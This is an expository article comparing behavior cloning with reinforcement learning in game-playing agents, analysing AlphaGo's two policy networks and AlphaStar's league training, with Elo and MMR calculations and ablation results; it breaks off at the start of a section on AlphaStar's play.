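# How Much Reinforcement Learning Adds to Imitation in Game-Playing Agents

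## Behavior cloning, reinforcement learning and how playing strength is measured

Several well-known game-playing programs learned by imitation before they learned from results. Their developers first trained a neural network to predict the moves in a large collection of games played by people. The network then played games of its own, and reinforcement learning (RL) made the moves that led to good results more likely. The developers often tested the network before and after RL, which provides a rare measurement of how much RL adds to imitation.

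Most of the figures come from four games. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Minecraft is an open-ended world of blocks in which players dig up materials and craft them into better tools, with no opponent they have to beat. NetHack is a single-player dungeon game, drawn in text, that generates new levels for each game and ends for good when the character dies.

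### Copying recorded play

A policy is a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes a description of the board or screen and outputs a probability for every available action. To play, the program either samples an action from those probabilities or takes the most probable one.

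Demonstrations are recorded games, by humans or by another program, broken down into pairs of a situation and the action the player took there. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict those actions. It does so by minimizing the loss

L = − Σ log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. A recorded move to which the network gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training lowers the total by shifting probability toward what the players did, and away from everything else. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, trained StarCraft II agents with this loss and likened the procedure to training a language model, with the player's next action in place of the next word. A policy produced by behavior cloning alone is a clone.

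The behavior cloning loss does not include reward. In a hypothetical position that occurs in 1,000 recorded games and has only two sensible moves, players chose move A 700 times and won 40% of those games, and chose move B 300 times and won 60%. A perfectly trained clone plays A 70% of the time and B 30%, even though B won more often. More data of the same kind would not change this, because the loss is already at its minimum.

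### Weighting moves by their results

Each small step of cloning changes the network's weights, θ, in the direction that makes a recorded action more probable:

Δθ ∝ ∇ log π(a|s), with a taken from a recorded game.

The simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, uses nearly the same step:

Δθ ∝ z · ∇ log π(a|s), with a taken from the agent's own game,

where z is the outcome, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, applied these two updates one after the other to a single network design in the Go program AlphaGo. The same pair of updates turns up in work on language models. There, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats imitation as a policy gradient whose weight is always 1 and whose data come from the teacher instead of the learner. So two things change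 when an agent moves from cloning to reinforcement learning, and they do different work.

Weighting each move by the game's result, z, makes training depend on winning. In the hypothetical position, move A has an average weight of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and move B has an average weight of +0.2, so repeated updates push the policy toward B until it hardly ever plays A. The signal is noisy because z is the result of the whole game. A good move in a lost game gets −1 and a blunder in a won game gets +1, and these errors cancel only over many games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, lost games drop out of the sum, leaving supervised learning on the agent's own wins. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out this resemblance for rewards with two values.

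Reinforcement learning has the advantage of training the agent on the situations its own play leads to, but it can reinforce an action only after the agent has tried it. If the only available moves are A and B, the average update toward B is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of B. This product is 0.21 at p = 30%, about 210 times smaller at p = 0.1%, and zero at p = 0. Reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the clone's coverage, which is the probability it already gives to successful behavior.

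### Why a clone can be weaker than its teachers

A behavior clone copies the mistakes of the players it imitates. If strong players overlook a certain threat in one game out of ten, an accurate clone does too.

A clone also averages over players of different strength. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves for an idealized case that a clone cannot do better than its best teacher if it fits its data perfectly and draws its moves from the probabilities it has learned. Its move probabilities are then the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards. Mathieu and colleagues similarly describe their StarCraft II clone as a "smoothed version" of all the policies behind the data. Averaging may do more damage over a whole game than the proof suggests, since the proof treats each decision separately. A player who opens with one expert's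 early attack and continues with another's slow build-up may complete neither plan. But a clone that always takes its most probable move can be stronger than its average teacher, because this works like a majority vote in which the scattered errors of many players cancel out.

A subtler problem is that a clone can drift away from the situations in its demonstrations. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the players never went. With no examples to follow there, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per step in situations like those in the data, and the game lasts T steps. The chances of a first mistake add up to at most Tε, and a first mistake can lead to mistakes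 on at most T steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the clone would average 0.2 mistakes per game if one mistake did not make others more likely, and up to 40 in the worst case.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner plays, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover quickly from a learner's mistake, the upper bound on the learner's loss grows in proportion to the game length T instead of T². Reinforcement learning also trains the agent on situations that its own mistakes create, but uses the result of the game instead of an expert's labels. Some of the improvement measured after reinforcement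 learning could therefore come from better recovery from mistakes rather than better planning.

The T² formula does not settle how much drift matters in practice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found sufficient assumptions, some of which fit game agents well. The policy must be trained with the logarithmic loss given above and use the same weights at every step, as an ordinary network does. If the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation, the worst-case loss of reward then grows only linearly with the length of the task. It does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range, as it does when the only reward is a win or a loss. In the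 paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not make the clones fall further behind their teachers.

Two of the conditions are doubtful for human games. Players vary their choices, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when the teacher does this and reward accumulates step by step. The theory also assumes that the network can represent the teacher's policy exactly. That is a demanding assumption for a network that picks a Go move in a single pass, when the human it copies may have spent minutes reading ahead. Drift is therefore best treated as a possible cause of a clone's weakness and checked separately for each game.

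### Value functions, self-play, offline learning and the KL penalty

A value function is a learned estimate of the expected outcome from a given situation if play continues under a stated policy. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, a value of 0.6 corresponds to winning 80% of the time. Subtracting the value from the outcome gives a better training weight than the outcome alone, because a win then changes the policy a lot if the position was bad and very little if it was already won.

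Self-play means training by playing against current or earlier copies of the same agent. It supplies an unlimited number of opponents that improve as the agent does. However, the agent can learn tricks that work only against its latest version, so Silver and colleagues drew AlphaGo's training opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions.

Offline RL is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded games, with no new play. It uses the outcomes that cloning ignores, so in the invented position it could learn from the 1,000 games that B is the better move. But it cannot try a third move that is not in those games, so if the value function overrates such a move, no new game will correct the error.

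A KL penalty is a training term that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the clone. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in one common form the penalty in situation s is

Σ π(a|s) · log [π(a|s) / π_clone(a|s)],

summed over the actions. Training subtracts this quantity, times a chosen coefficient, from the reward. Raising move B from 30% to 60% in the two-move position costs 0.19 before the coefficient. Raising it to 60% from 0.1% costs about 3.5. The penalty thus protects what the clone has learned, and it charges most for behavior that the clone almost never shows. Mathieu and colleagues concluded that staying close to the players' policy, or to its value function, was important for making offline RL work on StarCraft II.

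### Turning wins into ratings

Developers usually report the strength of Go and StarCraft II agents as a win rate against a named opponent or as an Elo rating, a scale first designed for chess. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win rate of p corresponds to a rating difference of 400 · log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). An 80% win rate is four wins for every loss, which gives 400 · log₁₀ 4, or about 241 points. A 90% win rate gives 382 points and a 99% win rate gives 798. A perfect score has no finite equivalent. FIDE, the international chess federation, treats the difference as indeterminate in that case and enters 800 points by convention (FIDE, 2023). StarCraft II's official ladder uses a similar scale called MMR, which runs from 0 to roughly 7,000. A rating above 3,500 puts a player in the top 22%.

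Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players whose results are linked. An agent rated 1,500 in one laboratory's tournament may be far stronger or weaker than an agent rated 1,500 in another's. The formula also assumes that strength is transitive. If B beats A 80% of the time and C beats B 80% of the time, the ratings imply that C beats A 94% of the time, even if A and C have never played each other.

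Real agents sometimes break this rule. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined published results for the commercial Go program Zen and two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one relying on its policy network and the other on its value network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these results picked the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) names StarCraft II as another game where such cycles can occur. A head-to-head result between an agent and its own clone is therefore reliable evidence about that pairing, but weaker evidence about how either would perform against other opponents.

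Minecraft and NetHack agents have no opponent to be rated against, so their developers report how often the agent obtains a given item or how many points it scores.

### Two readings of a gain

RL fine-tuning is reinforcement learning that starts from the weights of a behavior-cloned agent. If the fine-tuned agent beats the original clone in 80% of games, that corresponds to an Elo advantage of about 241 points. This difference measures how much the agent improved, but not how its play changed.

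The improvement may be sharpening, which means that reinforcement learning has made successful behavior more frequent where the clone already produced it at a usable rate. For example, a Go clone might face positions in which a particular sequence captures a large group of stones. Before reinforcement learning, it already finds the sequence in 30 games out of 100, and afterward it finds it in 95.

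Alternatively, the agent may have acquired a new skill, meaning successful behavior that the clone does not produce in any feasible number of attempts. Suppose a StarCraft II clone was trained on games by people who never used a certain opening. The clone never plays it in ten million games, while the fine-tuned agent plays it regularly and wins.

Whether a skill counts as new under this definition depends on how many attempts are considered "feasible". If a task takes 20 steps and the clone gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If the fine-tuned agent then succeeds, someone who can run only a thousand attempts would record a new skill, while someone who can run ten million would record sharpening. Anyone reporting either result has to state how many attempts the clone was allowed, which is the k in pass@k, the probability that at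 least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

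## Retraining a move predictor to win: AlphaGo's two policy networks

AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2016, allows an unusually clean comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained two policy networks of identical design. The first, a clone, learned only to predict human moves. The second started as a copy of the first and then trained on the results of its own games, so the differences in their play come from that extra training. DeepMind compared the networks as stand-alone players and as parts of the complete program, which beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. The second network was the stronger stand-alone player, but the clone did better in part of the comparison within the complete program.

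### Two stages of training

Silver and colleagues began with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 online games played on the KGS Go Server by strong amateurs ranked 6 to 9 dan. They kept one million positions for testing and trained on the rest, in all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The network had 13 layers. Its input was 48 grids that marked the stones and some simple facts about them, such as how many empty points bordered each group and how long ago each stone was played.

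The best version of this clone predicted 57.0% of the moves in the test positions. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, had reached 44.4%, the best result from any other research group. The 57.0% came from an enlarged network whose predictions the team averaged over all eight orientations of the board. The smaller network that AlphaGo used in matches predicted 55.4%. Even before reinforcement learning, a small gain in accuracy could add a good deal of strength. Without any search, a network that predicted 55.9% of moves beat the 55.4% network in 67% of games, a gap of about 123 Elo points.

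For the second stage, the team copied the clone's weights into a new network and trained it with REINFORCE. The current network played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with the win or loss as its only reward. After every 500 batches of 128 games, the team added a copy of the current network to the pool of opponents. Training ran for 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 graphics processors, compared with about three weeks for the cloning stage. The update included no KL penalty to keep the network close to human play. The team later ran the procedure again and subtracted a value network's estimate from each result, which gave a small further improvement.

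A Go clone gives REINFORCE good coverage of the moves that experts play. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) tested an earlier clone, trained on KGS games, in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its most probable move matched the expert's in 55% of positions, but the expert's move was among its ten most probable in 94%. So in most positions, reinforcement learning could find an expert's move among those the clone already gave some probability. The 94% figure does not measure coverage of strong moves that experts overlook.

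### The match between the two networks

Playing without search, the RL network won more than 80% of its games against the clone, which corresponds to a gap of more than 241 Elo points. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank on KGS, so reinforcement learning added about one rank in this pairing.

Some of that gap may come from the way the networks chose their moves. The RL network sampled each move from its output probabilities. Silver and colleagues do not state how the clone chose, but if it also sampled, its occasional improbable moves would have hurt its results. A clone with a 2% chance of a losing blunder on each turn would blunder at least once in 78% of games, assuming it plays 75 turns, one player's share of a typical game. Cutting the chance to 0.5% would lower that figure to 31%. Reinforcement learning can do this by shifting probability from poor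 moves to the moves the clone already plays most often. But always playing the clone's most probable move might achieve much the same with no further training.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) avoided this problem by having each network play its most probable move in test matches of the board game Hex. They did this because two networks can differ in how widely they spread their probabilities. Silver and colleagues reported no such match between AlphaGo's two networks. Such a match would have shown how much of the RL network's advantage remained once the clone stopped playing moves it rated as unlikely.

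Averaging over players of different strengths could also account for some of the clone's weakness. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the rank of the player whose move it had to predict as an extra input. When they set this input to 1 dan, the network won 49% of games against a fixed opponent. When they set it to 9 dan, it won 68%, an improvement of about 135 Elo points, although with a wide margin of error. So imitation can recover some of the lost strength without any reward if the network receives the player's rank. AlphaGo's clone had no rank input, but it had less to gain from one because the players it imitated covered a narrower range of strength.

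Reinforcement learning may also have repaired a weakness that Clark and Storkey anticipated. They left previous moves out of their network's input because a network that sees the last few moves can come to rely on an expert having played them, which is no longer true once the network itself is playing. AlphaGo's clone did receive previous moves. The RL stage then trained it on games made up of its own moves, where relying on expert play would no longer help it win. This is the drift problem from the previous section, but the AlphaGo team did not measure how much fixing it helped.

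The pool of training opponents also began with the clone's weights. The RL network had therefore practiced against the clone and could have learned to exploit its particular mistakes. A match against a program built on different principles is a more independent test.

### What the Pachi result measures

Pachi was the strongest open-source Go program at the time, and it chooses its moves by simulating many games from the current position. The RL network, which did no search, won 85% of games against a version of Pachi that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11% scored by the previous best network trained only by supervised learning. Accounts of AlphaGo often quote the two figures together, so readers can easily mistake them for measurements of the same network before and after reinforcement learning.

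The 11% figure comes from the 2014 network of Maddison and colleagues, not the network that reinforcement learning started from. The 2014 network had 12 layers instead of 13, and its input described the board in less detail. It was still the team's own earlier work, since Maddison and his three colleagues all went on to co-write the AlphaGo paper.

AlphaGo's own clone was much stronger. In the ratings from the team's tournament, the clone playing without search has 1517 points and Pachi has 1298. The Elo formula turns this difference of 219 points into a predicted win rate:

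P(clone beats Pachi) = 1 / (1 + 10^((1298 − 1517)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5475)) ≈ 0.78.

This 78% is an inference from ratings. (The AlphaGo paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give 63%, but its statement that 230 points mean a 79% chance of winning fits only the version with 10.)

The paper's cross-table also contains the clone's direct score against Pachi, which is considerably lower than the ratings predict. The clone won 55% of the games, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 62%. The ratings overestimate it against Fuego, another open-source program, too. They predict that the clone would win 89% of games, but it won 65%. An Elo rating is a compromise among results against many opponents, and Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle of programs beating each other in this tournament, so direct results are a better guide where they exist.

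Even so, 55% and 85% do not make a clean before-and-after pair, because the two networks faced Pachi under different conditions.

| Network | How it chose moves | Pachi's simulations per move | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of Maddison and colleagues | Most probable move | 10,000 | 47% |
| Same clone | Most probable move | 100,000 | 11% |
| AlphaGo's clone | Not stated | 400,000 | 55% |
| AlphaGo's RL network | Sampled | 100,000 | 85% |

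AlphaGo's clone faced a Pachi set to run four times as many simulations, although a limit of five seconds per move may have cut some of Pachi's searches short. A tenfold increase in Pachi's simulations lowered the 2014 clone's rating against it by about 345 Elo points. If Pachi's strength kept rising at that rate, a fourfold increase would be worth about 208 points, and AlphaGo's clone would have won about 80% of games against the weaker setting. Reinforcement learning would then have added only about 60 points against Pachi. If the extra simulations made no difference, it would have added about 266. The real figure probably lies between these two, and not knowing how the clone chose its moves adds further uncertainty.

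Raising the win rate against Pachi from 11% to 85% takes a gain of about 664 Elo points. AlphaGo's imitation-only network gained about 398 of them by reaching 55%, against a version of Pachi that was presumably at least as strong as the one in the 11% result. On these figures, better imitation accounts for at least 60% of an improvement that the popular contrast between 11% and 85% seems to credit to reinforcement learning.

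Against Fuego, with the number of simulations held at 100,000, the 2014 clone won 12.5% of its games and AlphaGo's clone won 65%. Neither clone was trained with reinforcement learning. They predicted human moves almost equally well, at 55.2% and 55.4%, so prediction accuracy does not explain the difference in win rate.

### The ranking inside the search

The complete AlphaGo combined its networks with a tree search, which explored possible continuations from the current position. At each step, the search followed the move with the highest sum of estimated value so far and a bonus. The bonus grew with the probability a policy network gave the move and shrank as the search revisited it. When the search reached a new position, it averaged a value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. AlphaGo then played the move that the search had visited most.

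Silver and colleagues tried both policy networks as the source of those probabilities, and the clone worked better, though they gave no win rate for the comparison. Speed cannot be the reason, since the two networks have the same design and take equally long to evaluate a position. In another of the team's tests, the enlarged 57.0% network beat the match network in 69% of games without search but in only 5% when each guided a search, because it took more than ten times as long to evaluate each position.

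The team's explanation for the clone's success is that humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. The formula for the bonus makes this plausible. For a move that the search has not yet tried, the bonus is

5 · P · √N,

where P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and 5 is the constant that AlphaGo used. Suppose an untried move needs a bonus of 0.3 before the search will look at it. A move with a probability of 1% gets there after 36 simulations, one with 0.1% after 3,600, and one with 0.01% after 360,000. A player without search loses almost nothing by cutting a decent alternative from 1% to 0.01%, as long as its favorite move is sound. A search that does the same may never examine the alternative in time to discover that the favorite fails.

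Silver and colleagues introduced this explanation with the word "presumably" and reported no test of it. One test would be to flatten the RL network's probabilities before the search uses them. If the flattened network then performed as well as the clone, reinforcement learning had made the probabilities too extreme but kept the moves in a good order. If it still performed worse, reinforcement learning had made the order itself worse. The search already had a setting that adjusted the spread of the clone's probabilities, so the test would have required few changes to it.

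Other forms of reinforcement learning are less likely to narrow a policy in this way. Anthony and colleagues followed AlphaGo's procedure in Hex, applying REINFORCE to a network trained by imitation, and compared it with Expert Iteration, which trains the policy to match how often a tree search visited each move. The developers of AlphaGo Zero arrived at the same method independently. From the same starting network, Expert Iteration produced stronger policies faster. Anthony and colleagues chose visit counts as the training target partly because later searches need sensible probabilities even for moves that the current player would reject. A different algorithm might therefore have strengthened AlphaGo's imitation-trained network more than a day of REINFORCE did, and narrowed it less.

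The RL network was more useful than the clone for judging positions. AlphaGo's value network estimated who would win if the RL network played both sides to the end of the game. The team first trained a value network on the human games, but it memorized their results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Training instead on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, reduced the error on new positions to 0.234. The clone could also have generated such games, but when the team compared value functions derived from the two policies, the one from the RL network worked better in the search.

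Values are more accurate when they come from a more reliable player. For example, a position may be won only if the player finds a particular capture. If a policy finds the capture and wins in 30% of games and loses the rest, the position's value under that policy is −0.4. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95%, the value becomes +0.9, much closer to the +1 that perfect play would earn. The RL network's concentration on the best move made it a poor guide for the search, but is an advantage here.

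The RL network was better at choosing a move immediately, and its games were a better basis for judging positions, but the clone retained more useful information about which other moves were worth considering. It is therefore misleading to call the RL network more capable without specifying the task. Sharpening would produce this kind of gain in reliability and loss of variety. But Silver and colleagues did not measure how often the clone would have found the RL network's winning moves in repeated attempts, so some of those moves could still reflect new skills.

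Reinforcement learning influenced AlphaGo's moves only through the value network, so it can't have added more strength than the value network did. In the tournament, Silver and colleagues entered a version with no value network. It combined the clone with search and quick simulated games, and no part of it came from reinforcement learning. This version reached a rating of 2416, about 900 points above the clone without search, and won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs. The full AlphaGo beat it in 95% of games and was rated about 510 points higher. Reinforcement learning accounts for at most those 510 points, and probably fewer, because a value network trained on the clone's games would have closed part of the gap.

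## League training with a penalty for leaving human play: AlphaStar before and after

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft II program, to win, but penalized it for departing from a clone of human players. AlphaGo's RL network had no such penalty. DeepMind then entered both AlphaStar's clone and the finished agent on the game's public ladder, and ran separate experiments that removed parts of the human data.

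StarCraft II players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ options for each. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

### Imitation in two steps

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained one clone for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. They summarized the player's strategy in each game as a statistic called z. It records the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point. The network received z 90% of the time and a blank the other 10%, so it learned both to carry out a given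 strategy and to choose one itself.

The team then trained the clone further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss games, this raised its win rate against Elite, a computer opponent built into StarCraft II, from 87% to 96%, a gain of about 222 Elo points from better examples alone. Elite is not a demanding opponent, however. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of an earlier version, put it at around the Gold league, the third-lowest of the ladder's seven.

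This second step made some use of results by keeping only the winners' games, so it was not quite pure imitation. It also changed both the strength of the players and the outcome of the games, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

### Reinforcement learning in a league

In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. During training only, its value function also took the opponent's observations as input, which made its estimates less noisy. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

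The agents trained against one another in what DeepMind called a league. It had three types of agent, all of which began as copies of the clone:

- Main agents, one for each race, had to beat everyone. They spent about half of their games on past players in the league, with the hardest opponents coming up most often, and much of the rest on each other.
- Main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Each time one joined the league as a fixed opponent, DeepMind reset the learning copy to the clone.
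- League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They had a 25% chance of a reset whenever they added a copy of themselves.

The preference for hard opponents could be steep, because each opponent's sampling weight was the agent's probability of losing to it, raised to a power. With a power of two, an opponent that the agent beat in 50% of games would come up 25 times as often as one it beat in 90%. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 fixed players.

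Human play influenced this stage in two further ways. A KL penalty penalized the agents for diverging from the clone, which served as the reference policy. For the main agents, the training program also drew a z from a human game and sometimes gave extra reward for following it. One such reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. On the ladder, the agents received no z and chose their own strategies.

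*AlphaStar* (October 2019), DeepMind's second announcement with that short title, explains why restricting an agent can help it win. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an unrestricted agent concentrates on those. The others then look worse and worse because the agent no longer practices them.

Suppose a clone attacks with ground units in 90% of games and with flying units in 10%. Flying units would win more often once the agent could handle them well, but at first they lose more, so reinforcement learning makes them rarer. If their share p falls to 0.1%, the average update that could bring them back, which is proportional to p(1 − p), is about 90 times smaller than at the start. The KL penalty slows this decline by penalizing the agent for departing from the clone's behavior. The rewards for following z have a stronger effect because they lead the agent to use flying units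 in some games whether or not it currently wins with them.

### The test on Battle.net

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, in the summer of 2019. The agents played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the normal matchmaking system, and did not receive those opponents' identities. They did not learn from these games, according to *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a notice to players from the game's developer, Blizzard.

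The clone played 30 games with each race, starting from an unranked account. Its average rating was 3,699 MMR, above 84% of ranked players. The final agent also played 30 games with each race, and its ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

| Race | Clone's MMR | Final agent's MMR | Gain | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
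| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 | 18 of 30 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 | 25 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 | 18 of 30 |
| Average | 3,699 | 6,053 | about 2,350 | 61 of 90 |

The clone was far weaker than the best players it had imitated. Its last training games came from winners rated above 6,200, yet it ended up about 2,500 points below that threshold and only 200 above the weakest players in the larger collection. Reinforcement learning recovered most of that difference, but the final agent's average was still below 6,200, and only the Protoss agent passed it. Judging by ladder ratings, AlphaStar roughly caught up with the best players it had imitated, which doesn't require any strategy that those players lacked.

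Several conditions of the test limit what can be concluded from the ratings. The opponents had all agreed that they might face AlphaStar, though most players did agree. The agents played on only four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard had recently changed the selection and DeepMind did not retrain the agents. AlphaStar also played anonymously, so opponents could not study it and prepare a plan against it. These conditions applied to the clone as well, so they affect the comparison with humans more than the comparison between the two agents.

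An intermediate version, tested after 27 days in the league, reached the top 0.5% of players. After 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. DeepMind then stopped the test while the version's rating was still rising, so the difference between the intermediate and final ratings probably overstates what the last 17 days of training contributed.

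### From rating points to games won

MMR points are worth less than Elo points. For a player rated r against an opponent rated r′, the ladder's model gives

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r′) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In effect, the model treats each player's performance as varying from game to game around their rating, with a standard deviation of 400 points. The difference between two such performances has a standard deviation of 400 · √2, or 566, and a small allowance for uncertainty in the ratings brings this to 568.

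Under this model, a player who beats an opponent in 80% of games is rated 478 MMR points higher, compared with 241 points under Elo. The average gain of 2,350 MMR points is therefore about five such gaps. AlphaGo's RL network was about one such gap above its clone.

The model also predicts what would happen if the clone played the final agent directly:

P(clone wins) ≈ Φ(−2,350 / 568) = Φ(−4.14) ≈ 0.000017,

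or roughly one game in 60,000. This figure is useful as an illustration of the size of the gap, but it is a poor prediction. The model has good support for players of similar strength. When Vinyals and colleagues applied it to 200 games by the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch, they got a rating of 6,334, and Battle.net's own average was 6,336. But matchmaking mostly pairs players who are close in rating, so such games say little about a gap of 2,350 points.

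The choice of curve makes a large difference at a rating gap this wide. If a logistic curve, the type used for Elo, has the same slope as the ladder's model where players are evenly matched, the two curves' predicted win rates differ by only about half a percentage point at a gap of 400 points. At a gap of 2,350, the logistic curve predicts that the clone would win one game in about 740, around 80 times as often as the ladder's model predicts.

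Sampling error adds to the problem, because a rating based on thirty games between equal players has a standard error of about 130 MMR points. The prediction also ranges by race from about one game in 9,000 for Terran to one in 760,000 for Protoss.

Finally, the calculation assumes that results against humans carry over to a match between the agents. The final agent trained against descendants of the clone, so it might beat the clone even more reliably than the ratings imply. Newer main agents in the league consistently beat older ones, which fits a rating scale, but the exploiters were part of about three million rock–paper–scissors cycles, which do not. Only a direct match could settle the clone's chances, and at odds like these, its few wins might come mostly from rare errors by the stronger agent.

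### Taking the human data away

The ladder test compares a clone with an agent that differs from it in several ways. Vinyals and colleagues isolated some of these differences in a smaller experiment, using one map, Kairos Junction, and only Protoss against Protoss games. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 10¹⁰ steps, about a twentieth of what a main agent received in the full league, judging by the reported training speed. The runs had main agents but no exploiters, and the agents split their games evenly between self-play and past players.

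| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Clone, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, the built-in "very easy" opponent 418, and Elite 603. The agent with no human data had therefore learned something, but it was still weaker than the "very easy" opponent.

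Starting from the clone's weights made a large difference, but reinforcement learning without the penalty then added only 84 Elo points. That corresponds to winning 62% of games against the clone under the usual Elo formula, or about 55% under the flatter formula printed in the paper. Each rating comes from 11,000 games, so the luck of individual games can account for only a few points. The rating games don't show how much the result would change if DeepMind repeated the training.

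Lack of practice probably doesn't explain such a small gain. At AlphaStar's average pace of one decision every 370 milliseconds, 10¹⁰ steps amount to several million ten-minute games. AlphaGo gained more than 241 Elo points over its clone in 1.28 million games, with no penalty for leaving human play. A longer run might still have helped AlphaStar, but within this budget, training on the same kind of reward that worked well in Go barely improved on imitation.

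With the penalty, the gain over the clone rose from 84 points to 464, and adding z raised it to 604. The penalty helps by changing what reinforcement learning can do, since it has no effect on a clone that is not training and can't supply knowledge the clone lacks. The gain therefore can't be divided into 84 points from reinforcement learning and 520 from human data. Together, the two sources of learning reached 1,540 points, well above the 1,085 obtained by adding the scores for reinforcement learning alone (149) and imitation alone (936).

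The choice of opponents also mattered. Agents that trained only against a uniform mixture of past players reached 1,143, even with all the human data. Pure self-play reached 1,519 but produced more forgetting. Its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for a mixture of self-play and hard past opponents. Adding main exploiters to that mixture raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised them to 1,824, a total gain of 284 points.

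All these ratings depend on the opponents in the test, which were mostly early agents from the full league and agents trained to follow particular human strategies. An agent that has practiced human strategies has an advantage against them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human data helps against human-like opponents, the kind AlphaStar faced on the ladder, but weaker evidence about skill at StarCraft in general.

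A project at the Chinese company Tencent suggests that AlphaStar's training method is sensitive to scale. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, copied the setup for Zerg games, but their training data arrived at a small fraction of the original rate. Their imitation-trained agent beat Elite in 90% of games, with or without a z from a human game. League training then made the agent steadily stronger, but in several repeated runs the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days.

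Han and colleagues suspected too little exploration, and part of their solution was to add more imitation. They made several specialized clones, each trained on human games that featured a certain unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. They also added hand-written rules about which units counter which. After 57 days of training, the agent won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. They changed several things together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the specialized clones, but it fits the view that reinforcement learning in StarCraft needs a steady supply of varied human strategies.

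### What changed in AlphaStar's play

The clone's strategies varied from one game to the next, and it could already build every unit in the game. Anything new in the final AlphaStar agent's play must therefore be in how many units it built, when it built them, and how it used them.

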